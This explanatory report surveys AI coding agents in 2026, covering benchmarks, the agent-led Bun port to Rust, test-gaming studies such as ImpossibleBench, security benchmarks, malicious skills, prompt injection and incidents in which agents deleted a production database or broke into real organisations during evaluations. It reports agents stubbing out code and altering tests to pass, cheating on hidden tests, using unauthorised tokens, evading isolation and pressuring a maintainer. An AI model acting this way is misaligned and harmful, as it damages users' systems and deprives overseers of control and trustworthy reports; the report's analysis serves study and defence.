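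When a model solves nearly every task, choices in the analysis also start to affect its estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted attempts to cheat.

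In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. Reinforcement learning can reward code that passes tests, but judgment has no such automatic check.

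### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Bun had many such bugs. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects a large share of them before the program runs. But Sumner thought moving Bun to Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year, working on nothing else.

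Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, with him as the only supervising engineer. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product. The work went like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions down as a guide. Agents also worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
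2. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.
3. Agents translated the rest, with about 64 running at once at the peak. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning.
4. The new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed in parallel.
5. The agents then worked through the failing tests. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and in the end every test passed on all six platforms.

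When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions rather than the code. At first, the agents ran commands that hid or discarded one another's changes, so he banned those commands. Later, he told them to get the code to compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. The code then compiled, but the program would have done nothing useful, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

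The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That excludes Sumner's time and the work that followed the 11 days.

#### Why the old program helped so much

A request for new software leaves many decisions open, such as what should happen when a file is missing or a name contains a comma. Bun's Zig code was a very complete specification because an agent could look up nearly all of these decisions in it.

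Bun also had an unusually large set of tests. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. The tests are in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the agents could run the same ones on the Rust version. A new product has no existing code or tests to work from. The port is strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge, well-specified translation, but much weaker evidence of how well they can design a program.

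#### Defects found later

Even this specification had gaps. By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, which checks that something is true while a program runs. The Zig code updated a list of files inside an assertion, and Zig always performs the update. Rust leaves the equivalent assertion, including the update, out of versions built for release, so the program worked during development but failed for some users.

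Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner merged the port. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists many new features and fixes for more than 2,900 issues since version 1.3. Two weeks later, Bun 1.4.1 fixed 202 more issues. Its release notes label at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0, meaning things that had worked before. Among other problems, some downloads timed out too early, a standard command for deleting folders failed, and Macs on some company networks couldn't find certain addresses. Some of these regressions may have nothing to do with the port, since 1.4 included a lot of other new work. Version 1.4.3 fixed another 166 issues in October (Sumner, *Bun v1.4.3*, 2026).

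Some outside evidence supports the claim that the port made Bun more stable. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, repeated a test that had exposed a memory leak. The old version was using more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. A fault that had blocked Prisma's database connections also disappeared. Anthropic put the Rust version into its coding tool, Claude Code, in June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting the program.

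Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that someone altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which doesn't fully answer the complaint about altered ones. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, argues that Bun still has too many "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's compiler leaves some memory checks to the programmer. Sumner says these blocks make up about 4% of the code and that most are single lines, often calls to libraries in other languages.

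Piirainen also quotes Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, who blamed Bun's earlier problems on poor programming, including "abuse of assertions". The update hidden inside an assertion fits that description. If Kelley is right, careful work in Zig could have fixed many of the same bugs, and some of the improvement came from the effort put into the port rather than from Rust.

### More code, but not as many more results

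Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, it added that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

The 80% figure shows how much of the code a model wrote, but not how useful that code was. If a team that writes 200 lines a day by hand keeps doing so and adds 800 from a model, the model's share is 80%, whether or not anyone needed the extra lines. Measuring how much AI speeds up the research would be more informative. METR suggested in a heavily redacted November study that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America, but the redactions make this hard for outsiders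 to check.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied whether AI tools increase software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that coding activity rose by as much as 180%, while releases of new software versions rose by 30% and downloads did not rise to match. If both increases applied to the same projects, developers would be doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before.

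Several things could explain this gap. Writing code is only one step towards a release, and people still have to review what the agents write. Developers may also use the tools for small improvements they would previously have skipped, which could be worthwhile without leading to more releases. Downloads depend on how many people need a program, so better software doesn't always increase them. The gap shows that activity is a poor measure of what AI tools achieve, but it doesn't show that the extra code is worthless.

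Bun is an example of that gap. According to Piirainen, in the month before version 1.4, its main bot made 15,800 commits, or recorded changes, and Sumner made 790. The project had over 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. The release Sumner had announced for 7 July slipped by six weeks.

### What remains weak

Lee points out that benchmarks use self-contained tasks with clear goals and easy checks, whereas at work the goal may change halfway through and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Repository benchmarks exclude this difficulty by design. Auditors rightly call a task broken if its description leaves out a requirement, but programmers routinely get such requests at work and have to notice the gap and ask.

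One task of this type in METR's November tests required models to design new evaluations that METR could use. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A small group of specialists made these judgments, but people who request software judge it in much the same way, without a hidden test.

Agents also still struggle with open-ended research, even when they can do the programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question.

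METR found a similar limit on a task with a precise score, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already very fast version. The two best models were GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%. It also calculated the budget above which people would achieve more than each model for the same money, which was at most $3,300 for any of them. The agents were worth using for small, cheap improvements but soon ran out of good ones. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact figures are probably out of date. METR's November results are a better guide to the current models, which still show weak judgment.

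Long-term maintenance is harder to assess because the usual benchmarks score a change as soon as the agent finishes it. A change can pass every test today and still make next year's changes harder, for example by copying the same rule into ten files. The Bun port may eventually provide evidence, since its developers now maintain around 780,000 lines of Rust that agents mostly wrote. Sumner says the code feels very similar to the old version, which should help, but after half a year it is too early to tell.

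## Checking that generated code is correct and secure

Most coding benchmarks count a program as correct if it passes their tests, but such a program can still be wrong. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give the example of a function that ChatGPT wrote. It should return the numbers that two lists have in common, in increasing order and without repeats. In shortened form, it looks like this:

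```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the function's body finds the common numbers and sorts them. The second turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python doesn't guarantee the order of a set.

| First list | Second list | Correct result | Function's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
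| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three rows come from the HumanEval benchmark's tests, and the function passes them by luck. The standard version of Python keeps a very small set in eight slots and chooses a number's slot by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore come out in order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first. Only the last row has 8 in both lists.

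There are three separate questions to ask about a program like this:

- **Does it pass its tests?** Yes, it passes all the tests that came with the problem.
- **Does it meet its specification?** No, because the result is not always in increasing order.
- **Does the specification describe what the user wanted?** That depends on the user. Suppose the charity's employee wants the total of all payments that appear in both the bank statement and the donor records. If two donors gave €50 each, even a correct version of this function returns 50 only once, so her total is €50 too low.

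### Adding more tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests automatically. ChatGPT writes about 30 inputs for each problem, and the tool creates about 1,000 more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus then runs the generated program and a reference solution on every input and compares their outputs.

On HumanEval, this raised the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, had scored slightly lower than ChatGPT on the original tests but scored higher on the new ones, at 67.1%. A selection of about 16 tests per problem was almost as strict (GPT-4 scored 78.0%), so the choice of inputs mattered more than their number.

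Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One date-checking function rejected 31 December because its author had left out a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests caught the mistake.

These models are old, but weak tests are still a problem, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro showed. Scores also still depend heavily on what counts as a solution. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, which covers 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, GPT-6 Astra scores 69.4% by the "core" standard and 16.3% by the "strict" one, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 74.0% and 14.3%.

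### Passing the tests without doing the task

Weak tests can also change how a model behaves if developers use them to train it. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a hard problem. Seven are genuine attempts that fail, and the eighth recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Only the eighth earns a reward, so training makes the shortcut more likely and genuine attempts less likely. Selecting programs by their test results has a similar effect. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, an agent removed the markers that its evaluator relied on.

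*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models take such shortcuts. It changed the tests of existing benchmarks so that no program could both pass them and do what the description required. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer. For example, if the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, a test might require it to reject 7. The "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. A model that followed the instructions would therefore score 0%.

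GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve real projects with many files, but only 2.9% of those based on short contest problems. It passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Models either changed the tests or wrote code that treated the tests as special cases.

The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so a model that follows the test in the one-off version goes against them. Its choice could still be defended, because in a real project the description might be out of date and the test right. That defense does not apply to the conflicting version, where no ordinary program can satisfy both tests.

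The researchers found several ways to reduce the problem:

- **Clearer instructions.** On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the tasks with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. For o3, the strictest prompt still left 33%.
- **A way to stop.** When models could flag a task for a person to look at, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.
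- **Hidden tests.** Hiding the tests reduced the rate to almost zero, but models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them avoided that loss, though some shortcuts remained.

Monitoring the work with other language models was less reliable. The monitors detected 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

Newer models still take shortcuts. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, the model had obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

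| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. But counting them as failures is the best guide for someone who wants the work done, since a model that has only found the expected answer hasn't done it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR states that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

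### Proving a short loop correct

A machine-checked proof covers every allowed input, while tests cover only a sample. It needs a precondition, which states what must be true before the function runs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true afterwards. Here is a function that finds the largest donation in a list:

```python
def largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    i = 1
    while i < len(a):
        if a[i] > m:
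            m = a[i]
        i = i + 1
    return m
```

The precondition is that the list contains at least one number. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger.

The loop can run any number of times, so the proof can't go through each pass separately. Instead, it uses an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Here the invariant is that i is between 1 and the length of the list, and that m is the largest of the first i numbers. The proof has four steps:

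1. **Start.** i is 1 and m is the first number, so m is the largest of the first one. The precondition guarantees that there is a first number.
2. **Each pass.** Suppose m is the largest of the first i numbers. The next number is a[i], because Python counts from 0. If a[i] is larger than m, it is also larger than all the numbers before it, and the function stores it in m. Otherwise m stays the largest. The function then adds 1 to i, so the invariant is true again.
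3. **Result.** The loop ends when i is no longer less than the length of the list. By the invariant, i is not greater than the length either, so the two are equal and m is the largest number in the whole list.
4. **Termination.** Each pass brings i one closer to the length of the list, so the loop must end.

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof is valid. In Dafny, a language made for verification, and in Verus, a tool for Rust, programmers write the conditions and invariants into the code and an SMT solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, they usually have to construct more of the proof themselves. A language model can write both the code and the proof, and the user can run the checker without trusting the model.

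But the checker compares the code only with the specification. For the function "common", a complete postcondition has three parts: the result is in strictly increasing order, it contains only numbers that are in both lists, and it contains all of those numbers. ChatGPT's function violates the first part, so a sound checker would reject it. But if the specification omits the third part, the checker will accept a function that always returns an empty list, because an empty list satisfies the other two.

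### Vericoding

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can write code from a formal specification and prove that the code meets it. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts code that may have bugs. Each of the nine models usually had five attempts per task and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The harness rejected answers that changed the specification or told the checker to skip part of the proof.

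| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The models usually managed to write the code but struggled with the proof. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must account for the limits of real machines, such as how large a number can fit in the memory set aside for it. They suspect that models do worst with Lean because Lean training data is mostly mathematics.

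The researchers then inspected a small random sample of the successful solutions from each source and language. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but did not establish what the task's designers intended.

The solutions were also short, typically under 100 lines. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. On an easier test, where the model is given the code and only has to add what the proof needs, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also uses Dalek Bench, which tests whether models can complete and repair Lean proofs within an existing project, a task closer to ordinary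 software work than working on a single function.

### Attacking programs that work

A program can work for its users and still let an attacker in. But a security test alone can also be misleading. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out that a program that does nothing has no weaknesses. Searching code for known bad patterns is not enough either. The same paper cites a study of GitHub Copilot code in which an automatic scanner found the weakness it was looking for in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%.

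*BaxBench* (2025), by Vero and colleagues, tests each program for both correctness and security. A model writes the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server, for one of 28 scenarios. The benchmark runs functional tests on the program and then attacks it. For example, a calculator service should answer 5 when a user sends "3 + 4 − 2". An attacker might send a command instead, and a program that doesn't check its input will run it. A program counts as correct and secure only if it passes the functional tests and no attack succeeds.

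In Vero and colleagues' experiments, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites a newer published result, in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote code that was both correct and secure for 56.1% of tasks. When the prompt named the weaknesses that the attacks would target, the score rose to 68.6%. So on some tasks, the model could write secure code but did so only when told which weaknesses to avoid.

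Naming the weaknesses in advance isn't realistic, so Farinha tried giving the model relevant requirements from a general security manual. He ran Claude Opus 4.5 once on each of the 28 scenarios:

| Result | Ordinary prompt | With requirements from the manual | With the tested weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the functional tests | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Worked, but did not pass the security tests | 9 | 3 | 4 |
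| Worked and passed the security tests | 17 | 18 | 23 |

With the manual, the share of working programs that passed the security tests rose from 65% to 86%. But fewer programs worked, so the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Some of the failures came from flaws in the functional tests. For example, one test used the password "pass1", which the program rejected because it required at least eight characters. Farinha wrote the manual himself, and the results are tentative because there were only 28 scenarios.

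More recent studies disagree widely about how often agents write secure code:

| Study | Tasks | Agent | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | 450, based on 150 real vulnerabilities | Six agents, Claude Fable 5 best on security | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | 48 | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

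In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), the task descriptions never mention security. Every agent produced working but insecure code on at least 48% of the tasks. The tasks come from places where real software had a vulnerability, so they are probably harder than average, and the results don't show how much of all generated code is insecure. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tried a general instruction to write secure code. This made more programs secure, but fewer programs worked, so the share that were both secure and working rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%.

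The security of an agent's code also depends on the code around it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five agents, including ones using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on C and C++ projects. All five did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. On these projects, an agent succeeded if the project built and one particular attack failed. Unlike BaxBench, this measure doesn't check whether the new code works as intended, so an agent could succeed by leaving out the vulnerable feature.

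### Could proofs make generated code safer than human code?

Bursuc and colleagues argue that programmers rarely prove their software correct because a proof takes much more work than writing the code. If language models did that work cheaply, a proof could become a routine step before a program is released, and people might only have to write specifications. Proofs would be especially useful against attackers, who look for inputs that nobody tested. They mention a flaw in Bash, a widely used program for running commands, that went unnoticed for 25 years.

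The main objection is that a proof covers only what someone specified. If someone turned one of the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* descriptions into a formula without adding security requirements, a model could prove that its program met the formula and still leave the vulnerability in place. Even a long list of requirements can omit something important. In one of Farinha's scenarios, the manual supplied 41 requirements, but none limited how long the program could spend on a text pattern designed to overload it, and the program failed that test.

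This objection limits what a proof can show, but it also applies to tests and human review, since a reviewer can forget to ask about such a pattern. Some security requirements, such as never reading memory outside a list, are the same for nearly every program, so experts can write them once for others to reuse. When a specification is much shorter than the code, as it often is for sorting a list, it is easier to check than the program.

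There is little evidence about how generated code compares with human code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews a study in which Copilot worked on code where programmers had once introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the vulnerable code more often than it wrote the fix, but not always. In another study, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Both studies used early assistants.

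In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 186 features that programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. One agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of them and secure code for only 11.8%. This doesn't show that agents are worse than people, because the researchers chose only features that the original programmers had implemented insecurely.

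None of these studies compares proven generated code with ordinary human-written code. Proofs seem most likely to make generated code safer in small components with short, stable specifications, such as a function that reads a file format. The specification for a charity's whole donor website would have to state who may see each donor's record, and if it left out one of those rules, a program proven to meet it could still expose private data.

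## Running generated code with real permissions

The harm a faulty program can do depends on what it can access. A script that confuses two donors is only a nuisance if it runs on a copy of a charity's donor list. With write access to the live database and the mailing system, the same script could overwrite records and send one donor's tax receipt to another.

### From the sandbox to live data

Suppose the charity's agent writes a script that merges duplicate donor records. The usual path to the live database has six steps, which software teams worked out for code written by people:

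| Step | What happens | What changes if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The script runs on a copy of 50 records, cut off from other systems | A person who lacks access usually asks for it, but an agent may look for a way around the block |
| Review | A colleague reads the script | The agent can write code faster than colleagues can read it, and the reviewer may be another model |
| Credentials | The script gets a token, a kind of password for software | The agent may use any token that works, including one meant for something else |
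| Release | The script runs on the real records | The agent can go from a wrong guess to a deletion in seconds |
| Monitoring | Someone watches for errors and complaints | The agent may act too fast for a person to follow, so other software has to watch it |
| Reversal | The team restores the old records if necessary | The agent's account of what it did may be wrong, so the team needs logs and backups that the agent can't change |

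These steps protect the charity partly because different people carry them out. If one agent writes, tests, approves and releases the script, an assumption that two donors named Maria Jones are the same person may go unchecked at every step.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was supposed to do routine work in a test environment. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and the volume held both the live data and the backups.

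Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* explains that the agent could do this because it had found a token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token only to manage website addresses, but Railway gave every token full permissions. Railway's website let people undo a deletion for 48 hours, while its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that some of the data could not be recovered, but ITPro reports that Railway later recovered it.

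When Crane, the founder of PocketOS, questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is plausible, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. The role of the permissions is easier to establish, because a token limited to website addresses would have blocked the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning.

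Mondaq's article treats the incident as a failure of ordinary controls, since a careless contractor with the same token could have done the same damage. That is largely right, but the agent's judgment was also part of the problem. A careful employee would probably not have used a token from an unrelated file to delete something without checking what it was.

### Malicious skills and faulty ones

A skill that someone else wrote can bring harmful code into an agent that otherwise works well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched the files for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and watched what it did. Of these, 762 showed some warning sign, and two reviewers confirmed 157 of those as malicious.

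One of the 157 malicious skills was a calculator. Its description was harmless, but its script gave an attacker control of the user's computer. Skills like this run with all the permissions of the user who installs them, so an attacker doesn't need to break in first. One actor, who imitated well-known brands, published 54% of them. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

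That is about one skill in 630, but the true share may be higher. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that didn't match a pattern, and each test lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to act could have gone undetected. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an earlier survey, notes that registries may have deleted some of the worst skills before researchers could count them. The survey by Liu and colleagues doesn't establish how many people installed the malicious skills or were harmed by them.

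Registries scan for malicious skills, but scanners miss some. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared one registry's verdicts with those of three scanners and found that they disagreed.

Honest authors also publish dangerous skills by mistake. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public registry. Of the skills whose outside packages could be identified, 49.6% relied on a package version with a publicly known flaw, but text supplied by an agent could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

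The skill developers' own code was a smaller but more serious problem. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills in which text from an agent could run as a command. They tried to exploit 22 such flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21. A registry that ranks skills by the number of known flaws in their packages would therefore focus mostly on the less dangerous problem.

### Instructions hidden in data

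A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as text in the same conversation. An attacker can therefore write instructions on the page and hope that the agent follows them, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, an agent might take a city's name from a web page to use in a travel skill. If the page contains a command instead of the name, the agent may copy that command into the line that starts the skill.

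Li and colleagues tested this with a live agent and 200 of the skills their tools had flagged. The agent ran the planted command in 48.5% of the cases. In nearly all of them, the command ran in the agent's own shell, the program that starts other programs, before the skill began. It reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. Repairing the skills would therefore have left most of these attacks working, while a harness that passes text to skills without using a shell would have blocked most of them. The 48.5% applies only to flagged skills in a test, but skills with clean code are probably exposed too, because the route through the shell doesn't require a flaw in the skill.

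The same mistake has also occurred outside a planned test of this kind. During OpenAI's July incident, one agent hesitated to run code on another company's system because it had no authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitating agent took this as permission. The instruction came from another agent rather than a human attacker, but the hesitating agent still treated text it had found as an order from someone entitled to give one.

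### Security tests that reached real systems

Between April and July 2026, agents in security evaluations broke into real organisations' systems or tried to. These evaluations measure how well a model can attack computers, so testers ask it to break into something and often remove safeguards that would be present in the version customers use. Three accounts describe the conditions: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models.

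| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Restricted, but agents got around the restrictions | Open by mistake, though the prompt said there was none | Open on purpose |
| Missing safeguards | The protections and monitoring used for customers | Filters against misuse, and monitoring | The developers' filters against cyberattacks |
| Who discovered it | OpenAI's security monitoring, on 19 July | Anthropic, in a later review of old runs | AISI's security team, on the third day after it began |

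Most of the activity came from an internal research model at OpenAI. The model's agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, while looking for solutions to the evaluation. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

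The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This fits the ImpossibleBench results, in which some models cheated much less when they had a way to hand a task back. Some agents read the messages, concluded that the activity was wrong and left.

In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so their review can't confirm OpenAI's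 account of the earlier weeks.

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning, but continued the attack.

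In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then took the date, 2026, as evidence that it was in a simulation. In the remaining run, a newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

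AISI's August report lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed.

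The rates of 10 runs in 122 and six in 141,006 are not comparable, because AISI gave its agents open internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's test environments had none. Neither figure measures how often agents would behave like this for ordinary customers. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same evaluation when they had ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, though it was testing its own models after the fact.

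It is also unclear whether newer models behave better. Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped, but that was a single run. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Faults that outlast a session

A mistake in a saved skill persists from one session to the next, and other agents, possibly with different permissions, can load the skill too. A script that wrongly marks donors as duplicates does little harm while its agent can only read the database, but an agent with permission to delete records could load the same script the next day and delete valid ones.

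In SkillsBench, an agent saved its wrong assumption about millimetres and repeated the error in a new session. Of the ClawHub skills that relied on packages with known flaws, 78.3% had the problem when they were published, and Li and colleagues found that skill authors rarely fixed it. In AISI's evaluation, later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. OpenAI wiped its agents' message board when it rebuilt the affected system, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

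None of these studies and incident reports describes an agent that wrote a faulty skill for itself, passed it to other agents and so damaged a real company's systems. The accounts and messages were not saved skills, and the skills in the surveys came from registries, where people or their tools had published them. The risk of such damage is a fairly direct inference from how skills work.

### Can people still read it all?

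People can read code, but they can't read a model's weights. Reading the code revealed the missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the attack that Liu and colleagues found hidden in a calculator. An agent that acts through code should therefore be easier to supervise than one whose decisions leave no readable record.

The objection is that people have to do the reading. Li and colleagues needed about two person-months to label 3,428 flagged cases and check samples of them. Even experts don't always agree. Two experienced analysts who judged whether the authors' own code was exploitable had an agreement score of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

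The best evidence on volume comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that set out to double its output. The average number of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the paper attributes only part of this to AI, an increase of about 1.46 times.

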